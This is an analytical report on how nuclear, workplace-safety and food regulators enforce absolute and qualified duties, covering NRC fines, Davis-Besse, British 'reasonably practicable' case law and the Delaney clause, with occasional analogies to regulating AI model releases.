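For most violations at power reactors, inspectors assign a colour. Where they can estimate the risk, the colour depends on how much the problem increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000, white means up to 1 in 100,000, yellow means up to 1 in 10,000, and red means anything higher. A worse colour leads to more inspections and, in the worst cases, can lead to a shutdown. The NRC doesn't normally fine the operator as well, but it considers a fine if the violation had actual consequences.

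For other violations, the NRC uses "traditional enforcement", which assigns a severity level from I to IV. Level I violations caused or could have caused serious harm to safety or security, level II significant harm and level III moderate harm. Level IV violations are less serious but more than minor. Officials consider four matters:

- what actually happened
- what could credibly have happened
- whether the violation impeded the NRC's oversight
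- whether it was wilful

The NRC takes no formal action on minor violations, but the company must still correct them. It also issues no formal notice for most level IV violations if the company has an adequate system for correcting problems and uses it. The obligation to comply therefore remains even when the NRC imposes no penalty.

The levels partly avoid rewarding luck. Federal rules limit a worker's radiation dose to 5 rem a year. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (Crowell, 2025) includes a marked-up draft of the policy that lists a dose above that limit as an example of a level III violation. The draft also lists a "substantial potential" for such a dose as a level III example, even if nobody received one. The NRC uses this term when it was "fortuitous" that nobody exceeded the limit, and considers whether the company had proper controls.

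Whether a reactor operator is fined still depends partly on luck. A red finding means a plant was much closer to an accident than it should have been, but the operator may pay no fine if no harm followed. In these cases, the NRC relies on inspections and the threat of a shutdown.

### Calculating a fine

Under traditional enforcement, the NRC considers a fine for every violation at levels I to III. The basic amount depends mainly on the danger of the activity, then on what that class of company can pay. The policy's August 2025 table sets it at $360,000 for a power reactor and $18,000 for a university laboratory. Level I violations carry 100% of the basic amount, level II 80% and level III 50%.

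The NRC is supposed to set the reactor figure by rounding its legal maximum down to the nearest $10,000. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists that maximum as $372,240 per violation per day. It stayed the same this year because a government shutdown kept officials from collecting the October 2025 price data needed for the annual increase. Rounded down, it would be $370,000, so the fines below may be slightly too low.

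Suppose a reactor manager mistakenly gives the NRC wrong test data, and the NRC approves a change to the plant that it would otherwise have refused. Officials class this as a level III violation, so the base fine is 50% of $360,000, or $180,000. They then work through these steps:

1. They check whether this is the company's first non-wilful level III violation, with no other significant enforcement action against it in the past two years or two inspections, whichever period is longer. If so, they consider only whether it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. If it did, it pays nothing, and if not, it pays $180,000.
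2. If the company has a recent record, they also ask whether it deserves credit for finding the problem. With that credit, it again pays nothing after a good correction and $180,000 after a poor one.
3. Without that credit, it pays $180,000 after a good correction and $360,000 after a poor one.
4. They may finally raise or lower the result if it doesn't reflect the circumstances.

If this company had another violation 18 months ago but corrected the current problem well, its penalty would depend on who found the wrong data. It would pay $180,000 if NRC inspectors found the data easily, and nothing if its own auditors found it. That difference gives the company a reason to look for its own errors, which is also the reasoning behind leniency for self-reporting. Officials still give credit after an NRC discovery if the company couldn't reasonably have found the problem earlier.

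A company that corrects a violation slowly or incompletely pays at least the base fine, unless officials use their discretion to reduce it. So the NRC rewards a company's response to a violation more consistently than its earlier record.

A fine for one violation can't exceed the legal maximum for one day. This cap limits doubling at the top of the scale, so only level III fines can be fully doubled.

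| Severity level | Base fine for a reactor | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| I | $360,000 | $372,240 instead of $720,000 |
| II | $288,000 | $372,240 instead of $576,000 |
| III | $180,000 | $360,000 |

A company that handles a moderate violation badly could therefore pay almost as much as one that nearly causes a disaster. This leaves little marginal deterrence between the levels. The NRC can restore some of it by fining a company separately for each day of a violation, so one that lasted ten days could cost up to $3.7 million. It may do this when the violation is level III or more serious and the company knew about it and had a clear opportunity to correct it. Staff must consult the commissioners before proposing a daily fine.

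Even so, these are small sums for a power company. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $40,000 an hour, so the maximum fine for one day's violation equals about nine hours of sales. The NRC says it doesn't intend fines to put a company out of business or leave it unable to operate safely. It uses orders when it wants an activity to stop. Shutting that reactor for a month would cost the operator about $29 million in sales, so the power to issue orders probably deters companies more than fines do.

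One part of the scale comes close to Becker's formula. The NRC sets the base fines for losing or dumping a radioactive source at about three times the average cost of disposing of it safely. If a company saves *g* by dumping a source and risks a fine of 3*g*, dumping doesn't pay as long as the NRC catches more than one company in three. Few AI violations save a company an amount that is so easy to estimate, but skipping a required test might, since a regulator could find out what the test costs.

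### Why lies and missing reports count separately

The NRC uses traditional enforcement for wilful violations and those that impede its oversight, even at power reactors, where it normally rates other violations only by colour. The colour indicates how much a faulty part or procedure increased the chance of an accident. If a technician falsifies the inspection record of a valve that turns out to be sound, the added risk is almost zero and the finding would be green, but the NRC would have reason to doubt every other record the technician signed.

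The NRC keeps resident inspectors at operating plants, but they can't check everything, so it depends on companies to keep accurate records and report their own problems. Its policy therefore treats even accidental failures to report as important. A missing report can hide a violation that would otherwise have brought a much stronger response.

Wilful violations include deliberate violations, falsified records and careless disregard for the rules. Under the draft attached to Crowell's vote, they typically rate at least level III, however little physical danger they created. So do violations in which company officials failed to give the NRC correct information that would probably have changed its decision. If the information would not have changed the decision, the violation typically rates level IV. The NRC can also make an order effective immediately, without a prior hearing, if the violation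 was wilful.

A problem can have both a colour and a severity level. If a worker deliberately skips part of a repair and a safety pump then fails, inspectors can assign a colour for the broken pump and a severity level for the deliberate act. In the draft, the colour may influence the severity level, but the severity level shouldn't influence the colour. NRC Commissioner Crowell supported keeping both methods for such cases.

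Officials still consider the circumstances, including the person's seniority, what the company gained and how serious the underlying problem was, so honesty is not an absolute obligation in the full sense. If a junior employee acted alone, and the company found the violation, told the NRC promptly and took strong remedial action, the NRC may decide not to issue a formal notice, though a senior official must approve that leniency. But a minor violation becomes more serious if the company refuses to correct it within a reasonable time.

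The NRC doesn't normally cite a company for failing to report something it didn't know about, but it normally does if the company knew the facts and didn't realise it had to report them. This is fair to companies that couldn't have known, but by itself it would give companies a reason not to look for problems. Nuclear plant operators also have a separate duty to inspect and test their equipment, which weakens that incentive. A law that required AI developers to report dangerous capabilities but not to test for them would lack this safeguard.

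### The 2026 changes

The NRC revised its policy in February 2026 but kept this basic structure. The commissioners had approved the changes on 18 November 2025, according to *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The revision added examples of violations at several severity levels, clearer rules on lost radioactive sources and a section on the storage of spent fuel, according to the NRC's notice (2026). It also removed the general descriptions of the colours. The public could comment in December 2020, more than five years before the changes took effect. The notice names three organisations that commented, all from the nuclear industry.

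In July, the NRC changed the manual that its staff use to apply the policy. The *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) describes a new "Graded Approach Panel Process", meant to make the internal meetings that decide cases more efficient, and updated guidance on notices of enforcement discretion. It also tells staff to spend effort on disputed violations in proportion to the dispute, so the NRC now applies proportionality to its own workload as well as to companies' violations.

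The manual also shows how temporary leniency can become part of the rules. Since 2018, staff had followed interim guidance on workers who failed to keep constant watch over portable gauges, which contain radioactive material. The NRC withdrew that guidance because the revised policy includes a suitable example of the violation. At the same time, it told staff in new guidance not to cite certain violations of the fire-protection and reporting rules that involve electrical circuits. A company can at least read these exceptions before it acts, which it couldn't do if each inspector decided privately what to overlook.

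Bigger changes may follow. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed rewriting its rules on reactor licensing and safety oversight to make them more flexible and more closely based on risk. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports a separate NRC proposal to keep the current fixed limits on radiation doses but drop the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". That duty is qualified, like one used widely in British safety law.

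Dropping the qualified duty to reduce doses further would make the law simpler, since an inspector can read a dose from a badge but has to argue about what was reasonably achievable. But the fixed limits rest on a model in which every additional dose adds some risk. If that model is right, a worker who receives 4.9 rem in a year faces nearly the same danger as one who receives 5.1. The fixed limit alone gives the employer no reason to reduce the first worker's dose.

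### How often the NRC fines anyone

The NRC issued 71 "escalated" enforcement actions in 2025, down from 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. Escalated actions respond to violations at levels I to III and to findings worse than green, and they include actions against individuals. Users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals and industrial firms, received 46 of the 2025 actions, reactor operators 23 and fuel facilities two.

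The NRC issued a notice of violation without a fine in 56 cases. It proposed fines in only 12, for a total of $203,400, or an average of about $17,000. Two of the 12 involved wilful conduct. The base fine for a single level III violation at a reactor would have been almost as much as the year's total.

The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a success because it suggests that most companies find and correct their own violations, but the figures only partly support this. A company with a clean recent record pays no fine for a non-wilful level III violation if it corrects the problem well, even if NRC inspectors found it. The absence of a fine is better evidence that a company corrected a violation than that it found the violation itself. Reactor findings also rarely lead to fines unless they had actual consequences, so the lack of reactor fines in 2025 is weak evidence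 of how safely the plants operated.

### Davis-Besse

The worst recent failure of the NRC's discretion involved a limit that was written as absolute. The licence for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio allowed no leakage through the metal that contains the reactor's cooling water. If the operator found such a leak, it had to shut the reactor down within hours.

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. That August, the NRC asked operators of similar plants about their inspections, and it wanted those at highest risk to inspect by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but never issued it. Instead, they accepted a compromise that let the reactor run until 16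 February 2002, 47 days past the original date.

When workers inspected the lid in March, they found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The NRC rated the problem red. It later estimated the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, roughly 60 times the threshold for a red rating.

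The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. It also found that staff had, in effect, demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before ordering a shutdown, when they should have asked whether they still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected these conclusions and defended the decision as a safety judgement. If the inspector general was right, officials had allowed cost to influence the enforcement of adequate protection, which the 1987 ruling forbade.

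A strict deadline would have reduced the danger only slightly, because the hole had been growing for years and the plant would have closed just 47 days earlier. The ban on leaks applied throughout those years and should have closed the plant long before, but it could force a shutdown only if somebody found a leak. FirstEnergy had left boric acid deposits on the lid, which prevented a proper inspection. It then gave the NRC misleading accounts of its past inspections, and NRC staff relied on those accounts when they agreed to the delay.

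In April 2005, three years after the discovery, the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest at the time, and FirstEnergy paid it. In January 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid a criminal prosecution, and juries later convicted two engineers of misleading the NRC. The NRC's fine was less than 1% of the roughly $600 million that the plant's two-year closure cost the company in repairs and replacement power.

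Davis-Besse supports a mandatory response, but mainly if it applies to uncertainty as well as proven danger. A rule that closed any high-risk plant without a recent, complete inspection would have applied even if nobody had found the leak. It would also have closed some sound reactors in 2001, just as a ban on releasing AI models before their tests are complete would sometimes delay a safe one.

### The international standard and a Japanese plant

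Most nuclear regulators follow some version of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "graded approach". Under this approach, the strictness of controls should match, as far as practicable, the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control. A university research reactor therefore needs less scrutiny than a power station. The IAEA's safety standards also require enforcement to be proportionate to the safety significance of the violation, with responses ranging from a spoken warning to the loss of the licence.

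Under the graded approach, a regulator varies how strictly and in how much detail it applies its requirements, but a company may not ignore the ones it finds unimportant. The IAEA's standards don't bind national regulators unless their governments adopt them, and each country still decides which violations are serious enough to shut down a plant.

In 2021, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority treated poor security at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station by capacity, as serious. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had also run Fukushima Daiichi. In September 2020, an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had used a colleague's identity card to enter a central control room. Investigators then learned that intruder detectors had failed in several places and that TEPCO had not provided adequate substitutes.

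The regulator gave the security failures its worst rating, red on a scale similar to the American one, even though no radiation had been released and the reactors had been idle for years. In April 2021 it forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel at the site, so the company couldn't load a reactor and restart it. The order would last until inspectors were satisfied that TEPCO could find and correct its own problems. The regulator lifted it in December 2023, after 32 months.

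The ban wasn't automatic, since the regulator chose it after grading the violation. But once it was in force, TEPCO couldn't pay a fine instead or get it lifted by arguing that Japan needed the electricity. The decision was also easier than the NRC's at Davis-Besse, because the regulator was keeping idle reactors closed rather than disconnecting a plant that people relied on.

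## How does British safety law use both kinds of duty?

British workplace law contains both absolute and qualified duties, and injured workers have tested both in court for more than seventy years. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Many of the regulations under the Act omit this qualification, so an employer whose equipment fails can break the law no matter how careful it was.

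### What "reasonably practicable" means

The standard meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an underground roadway gave way. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's coal mines. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary, the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

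In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can leave out the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. The board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The judges rejected that comparison because only some roads needed the work, and the widow won.

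An employer must therefore still take a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE also quotes a passage from the case that gives cost less weight as the risk increases. As in the Canadian due-diligence defence, the employer has to prove that it did enough, and under the 1974 Act this applies even in a criminal trial.

Employers sometimes win. ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954) reports a House of Lords case about a roof fall in another mine, where the duty to secure the roof applied only so far as was reasonably practicable. The roof fell because of slickenside, a smooth fault hidden in the rock. The company tested its roofs by tapping them but did not prop them up. It was not liable because the danger was very rare, and props would have been expensive without giving anything like full protection. Under an absolute duty, the roof fall alone would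 have made the company liable.

### Putting numbers on gross disproportion

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's advice that a pipeline operators' association circulated, turns the test into a formula. A company may refuse a precaution if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

HSE accepts factors from 1 upwards, depending on matters such as the size of the risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a new nuclear plant to meet at least its Basic Safety Level, and its inspectors stop pressing for improvements once a plant reaches the stricter Basic Safety Objective. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that in practice the factor is 10 at the Basic Safety Level and 1 at the Basic Safety Objective.

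Suppose a new safety device would halve the risk of a fatal accident for 50 workers over 20 years. The table uses a value of £2 million for each prevented death, which is close to the figure British officials use, and ONR's two benchmarks for deaths in on-site accidents.

| | Plant at the Basic Safety Level | Plant at the Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death for each worker | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
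| Deaths the device would prevent | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Value of preventing them | £100,000 | £1,000 |
| Disproportion factor | 10 | 1 |
| Most the plant must spend | £1,000,000 | £1,000 |

If the device costs £400,000, the first plant must buy it, even though that is four times the value of the benefit, but the second plant can refuse. The second plant's workers face a risk 100 times lower, but the most it can be required to spend is 1,000 times lower, because the factor is lower too.

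The Ministry of Defence's (2019) risk guidance says that HSE will not consider a company's size or financial position when judging what is reasonably practicable, so being poor doesn't entitle a small firm to run a more dangerous machine. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazards, tells inspectors to count the risk to society as well as to the most exposed individual. That would matter for AI, where a model might add a tiny risk for each of many millions of people.

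Inspectors rarely do such sums. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that existing good practice is enough to decide the great majority of cases, and that formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis are for high hazards and complex or novel situations. Frontier AI is novel and has little settled good practice, so its regulator would face many cases that call for these methods. But the regulator would lack the figure in the table's first row, since nobody can measure the yearly chance that a given model will cause a catastrophe.

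### Two employers with no defence

In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), a worker hurt his thumb on a power-driven grinding wheel. The Factories Act 1937 required employers to securely fence every dangerous part of a machine. The company had fenced the wheel except for the gap through which workers held metal against it, and argued that nobody could use a grinding wheel without such a gap. The House of Lords rejected this defence and held that if secure fencing made the machine useless, the company could not lawfully use it.

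Ministers could make exceptions by regulation, and in 1970 they issued rules that allowed factories to leave part of a grinding wheel exposed. Factories could hardly have stopped grinding metal for the fifteen years before that. So the duty protected workers who sued after an accident, but it also made ordinary work unlawful and left inspectors to overlook it. An AI law that required a developer to prevent all harmful output would have the same defect, because no developer can currently do that while offering a useful model.

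*Stark v Post Office* (2000) applied a stricter duty. Part of the front brake on a postman's delivery bicycle snapped and jammed the wheel, throwing him over the handlebars. The Post Office, which had provided the bicycle, had a sound maintenance system, and even a perfect inspection would not have revealed the defect. But the regulations required employers to keep work equipment "in an efficient state, in efficient working order and in good repair". The Court of Appeal held that this duty was absolute and that the Post Office had broken it when the brake failed.

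Employers complained that such rulings condemned companies that had done everything right. If no inspection could have found the defect, liability gave the Post Office no reason to inspect more carefully, but it might still have given it a reason to buy better bicycles or replace them sooner. A court that looked only at its inspections would miss this. There was also a case for making the employer pay even when it was not at fault, because it chose the bicycle and profited from the postman's work, and British employers must carry insurance for injuries to their staff.

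In 2011, Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management who reviewed British safety law for the government, recommended that ministers reconsider the regulations that imposed strict liability. They could either qualify the duties with "reasonably practicable" where strict liability was unnecessary or stop people from suing over a breach.

Parliament chose the second option in section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. For accidents since 1 October 2013, a worker generally can't claim damages merely because an employer broke a health and safety regulation, though there are a few exceptions, including one for new and expectant mothers. A postman in Stark's position would now have to show that his employer was negligent or, under a 1969 law on defective equipment, that someone else, such as the manufacturer, was at fault.

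The employer's duty to keep the bicycle in good repair is still absolute, and breaching it is a crime. Parliament changed only who can act on the breach. The reform spared careful employers from lawsuits, but it also made it harder for injured workers to sue careless ones, because they rarely have the maintenance records. Enforcement of the absolute duties now depends mainly on inspectors, who can't visit every workplace.

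### The European challenge

The European Commission, by contrast, argued that the 1974 Act was too lenient. A 1989 directive gave employers a duty to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". The Commission read this duty as making employers liable even without fault, with a narrow exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events. It argued that the United Kingdom had weakened the duty by excusing employers when a precaution would cost too much.

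The Court of Justice dismissed *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05) in June 2007. It found that neither the directive's wording nor its history required liability without fault. It also held that the Commission, which had the burden of proof, had not shown how the British clause let employers do less than the directive required. The ruling therefore did not endorse gross disproportion in general.

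The ruling is consistent with *Urbán*, the tachograph case, because European judges accepted strict liability when a government had chosen it but would not read it into a directive that didn't clearly require it. AI laws also often use the word "ensure", and the British case shows that this word does not necessarily make a duty absolute.

### From a gap in safety to a prosecution

HSE inspectors use a guide called the Enforcement Management Model to choose their response. If they find a risk of serious personal injury, they deal with it at once, usually with a prohibition notice. They then compare the actual risk with the benchmark, which is the risk that would remain if the company obeyed the law. They judge each risk by how badly someone could be hurt and how likely that is. The difference between the two risks is the "risk gap", which they rate from nominal to extreme.

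If a workshop runs a circular saw without its guard, a serious injury is likely. With the guard, it would be a remote possibility, so the gap is very large. If the guard is in place but slightly loose, the gap may be small. The American NRC rates the severity of violations in a similar way, but the British model explicitly compares the risk with that in a lawful workplace.

Inspectors use the risk gap and the authority of the broken standard to find a starting point for enforcement, which can be advice, a letter, an improvement notice or a prosecution. They give more weight to a standard in a regulation or approved code than to one they had to work out from a general duty. They rate administrative failures, such as a missing document, separately because these may not create a measurable risk gap.

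Inspectors next consider the company's record, the harm it caused, its attitude and whether it broke the rule to save money. These factors can strengthen or weaken the response. Finally, they ask whether the result serves the public interest and how it will affect other companies. The model guides inspectors' discretion but does not replace it, and a manager reviews decisions that depart from the model.

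The model softens absolute duties considerably. Before the accident in *Stark*, the Post Office's bicycle seemed as safe as any other well-maintained bicycle. An inspector who examined it would have found no gap and had nothing to enforce, even though the duty was absolute. For a developer that released an AI model nine days before finishing a test, the gap would be small if other tests covered the same danger and large if none did. Enforcement would also be firmer if the law named the test.

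An improvement notice tells a company to fix a breach by a deadline, normally at least 21 days away. The company can appeal to a tribunal, but ignoring the notice is a separate offence, and judges held in *Deary v Mansion Hide Upholstery* (1983) that the company can't then argue that compliance was not reasonably practicable. So a notice can turn a qualified duty into an absolute one for a particular company. An AI regulator could use the same method where lawmakers can't write a precise rule in advance. The law would require reasonable safeguards, and once the regulator had specified them for a particular model, cost would no longer be an excuse.

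ONR uses its own version of the model, adapted to nuclear hazards. It can also direct a licensed site to shut down a plant or process, which the operator can't restart without ONR's consent. Most conditions in a nuclear site licence require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements", which leaves ONR to judge what is adequate.

Neither regulator can impose an ordinary fine itself, so each has to prosecute. Under the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, judges look at the company's culpability, the harm it risked and how likely that harm was. The offence is creating the risk, so a company can receive a large fine even if nobody was hurt, and judges can increase the fine if somebody was. For a company with turnover of at least £50 million, the starting point for the most serious breaches is £4 million, and the usual range goes up to £10 million.

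### The 2025 nuclear review

The British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, argued in November 2025 that the qualified duty is too strict in practice. It found that regulators often made decisions whose cost was out of proportion to the risk, and that companies gave in because arguing seemed harder than paying.

The main example is ONR's objective for the radiation dose to people outside a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. It is derived from a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. In the standard model of radiation harm, the added risk of death is 5% per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), so a dose of 0.02 millisieverts adds a risk of one in a million. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical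 procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

Officially, inspectors use the 0.02 figure only to decide when to stop asking for further safety measures. Fingleton argues that companies and inspectors treat it as a requirement, and that they come to treat good practice the same way. During the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors wanted to apply Sizewell B's 30-centimetre limit on lifting spent fuel, although Sizewell B has a different design. One proposed solution was a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken much time and money.

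Reed and colleagues found that data-protection regulators use guidance to soften absolute duties. The nuclear examples suggest that guidance can also make a qualified duty stricter, particularly where a few companies depend on the regulator's approval. But the nuclear evidence is selective. The taskforce gathered much of it in confidence from the sector and did not reference it, and its case studies concentrate on precautions that looked excessive, so they cannot show how many accidents the same caution prevented.

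Fingleton recommended that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should count as low enough unless there were strong reasons to decide otherwise. He also wanted to abolish the gross disproportion test. The case law on that test is inconsistent, since Lord Mance in a 2011 Supreme Court judgment called the phrase "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Under the proposed replacement, a precaution would have to be proportionate, given the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and any official guidance. Regulators would also consider whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* describes the new test as "substantively identical" to one the law firm had submitted.

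In the worked example, the first plant must spend up to £1 million. If regulators took "proportionate" to mean a factor of 1, this limit would fall to £100,000 and the £400,000 device would no longer be compulsory. They might still use a higher factor for grave hazards, since the proposed test includes the level of risk. The clause about desirable activities could matter just as much, because an AI developer could invoke it against almost any delay to a release.

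### What the government has done

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, supported the recommendations but was ambiguous about this one. In one passage, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would keep the existing test. In another, it promised to clarify the legal definition of proportionality with regard to Fingleton's proposal, which could replace that test. It also promised to consult by summer 2026 and not to reduce protection for workers or the public.

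It did not change the absolute legal dose limits, which remain 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. Operators must meet them whatever the cost. The British worker limit is two-fifths of the American one, and British operators must also reduce doses further where reasonably practicable. An expert panel was to advise by June on what counts as a broadly acceptable nuclear risk.

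The government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth when it carries out its functions. American judges barred the NRC from considering even cost when it defines adequate protection. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a barristers' commentary, asks how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. A regulator that must consider growth may find it harder to close a plant that the government wants open.

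ONR has begun to revise its guidance. It consulted on new safety assessment principles from 27 July to 18 September and expects to publish them in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026). It has also issued a policy stating that good practice is not prescribed in law. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September. Some of the promised clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late, so ONR is rewriting its numerical targets before ministers have settled what level of risk those targets should represent.

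## How have rigid duties worked in food, banking and aviation?

American lawmakers have removed most of officials' discretion over food additives that cause cancer and banks that run short of capital. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe have instead become more flexible, and now correct most honest mistakes without penalties.

### A ban at any dose

The Delaney clause is named after James Delaney, a congressman who objected when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a cancer-causing pesticide, in food. The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) quotes him as saying that the door to carcinogens in food "should be slammed shut and locked". Congress put his wording into laws on food additives in 1958 and colour additives in 1960. Under the clause, an additive counts as unsafe at any dose if tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals.

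The clause lets the FDA decide whether a test was appropriate and whether it showed cancer. If the agency finds that it did, the ban is automatic. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary then responsible for the FDA, defended this rule to Congress by saying that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He promised to ask for more discretion when scientists found a way to set one.

In the 1980s the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though both caused cancer in laboratory animals. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), government scientists estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA wanted to ignore any risk below 1 in a million. The cosmetics industry estimated that a person runs a 1 in a million risk by eating one peanut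 with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mould toxin, every 250 days.

These risks are tiny for one person. But under the worst-case estimates, if all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had used the dyes for life, the orange dye would have caused about 0.01 cancers and the red dye about 27.

The judges accepted the estimates and called the risks trivial, but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". Courts usually let an agency ignore trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the judges concluded that it had been. They thought Congress had been rigid because it was alarmed about cancer, saw little value in food and lipstick colours, and expected to change the law if the science changed.

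The FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk to people didn't "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The judges rejected this too, because it would have let officials undo the ban by reclassifying the dye. But the ban's scope still depended on other definitions. In 1984 another appeals court had let the FDA approve Green No. 5, which contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

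The D.C. Circuit noted that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer that couldn't use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way and had a risk of 1 in 10 million. The FDA could approve the second dye because the clause covered only cancer.

### The same pesticide under two rules

The Delaney clause created a different problem with pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on how much of each pesticide can remain on food. For raw crops, it weighed the risks against the benefits to the food supply. But if processing concentrated a residue above the raw limit, as can happen when grapes become raisins, the law treated the residue as a food additive and the clause applied.

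The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) compared four policies, using estimates for 28 pesticides that caused or might cause tumours.

| Policy | Cut in estimated cancer risk |
|---|---|
| No risk allowed in any food | 100% |
| No risk allowed in processed food | 55% |
| At most 1 in a million for each pesticide and crop, raw and processed | 98% |
| At most 1 in a million, counting processed food only | 35% |

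In line with EPA's policy, the council assumed that banning a pesticide's residue in processed food would also end the pesticide's use on the raw crop. Under the third policy, EPA would have revoked only 32% of its limits for these pesticides, so farmers could have kept most uses.

Critics of the clause often compare the 98% with the 55%, which confuses the clause's narrow coverage with its rigidity. About 45% of the estimated risk came from foods that the clause didn't reach because EPA considered them to have no processed form, including meat, milk and many vegetables. A total ban covering all food would have removed more risk than the 1-in-a-million rule. The real argument against rigidity is that removing the last 2% of the risk would have meant farmers losing the other 68% of the permitted uses.

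All these figures are rough. The council assumed every residue was at its legal maximum and asked readers to focus on the general pattern rather than the individual numbers. It also found that banning fungicides one at a time could sometimes increase the total risk, because farmers would switch to a riskier one that EPA had not yet acted on.

EPA adopted a negligible-risk policy for processed food in 1988. The Ninth Circuit set it aside in 1992 in a case about four pesticides: benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin. EPA had found that all four caused cancer but had kept its rules allowing them. The judges acknowledged that experts thought the clause unwise, but held that only Congress could change it. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned as a result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*.

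Before the court rulings, the ban had little effect on old pesticides. Issues in Science and Technology's *Pesticides* describes it as so stringent that officials rarely enforced it. The rulings ended that informal leniency, and Congress had to either accept widespread bans or rewrite the rule.

Congress rewrote the rule in August 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that the Food Quality Protection Act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. Growers, chemical suppliers and environmental groups supported the act. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* explains that the agency must count exposure from drinking water as well as food, and must consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

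Congress replaced the ban on any risk from pesticide residues with a strict limit on risk, and left the original clause in force for other additives. Cost matters only under a narrow exception, which permits higher residues where a pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a serious disruption to the food supply. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* predicted that manufacturers would seldom use the exception, since it could at most double the permitted residue.

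### Red No. 3

One of those additives was Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye in sweets, cakes and some medicines. The FDA ended its use in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin after finding that it caused cancer in rats (FDA, 1990), but it remained legal in food for another 35 years.

The difference was procedural. The dye's approval for cosmetics was provisional and lapsed when the FDA declined to extend it, but its approval for food had been permanent since 1969. The FDA had to revoke the food approval separately, and the clause set no deadline for doing so. The agency acted only after consumer groups petitioned it in 2022. It had therefore exercised discretion for decades over enforcing a ban that was mandatory on paper, even though the relevant finding had not changed.

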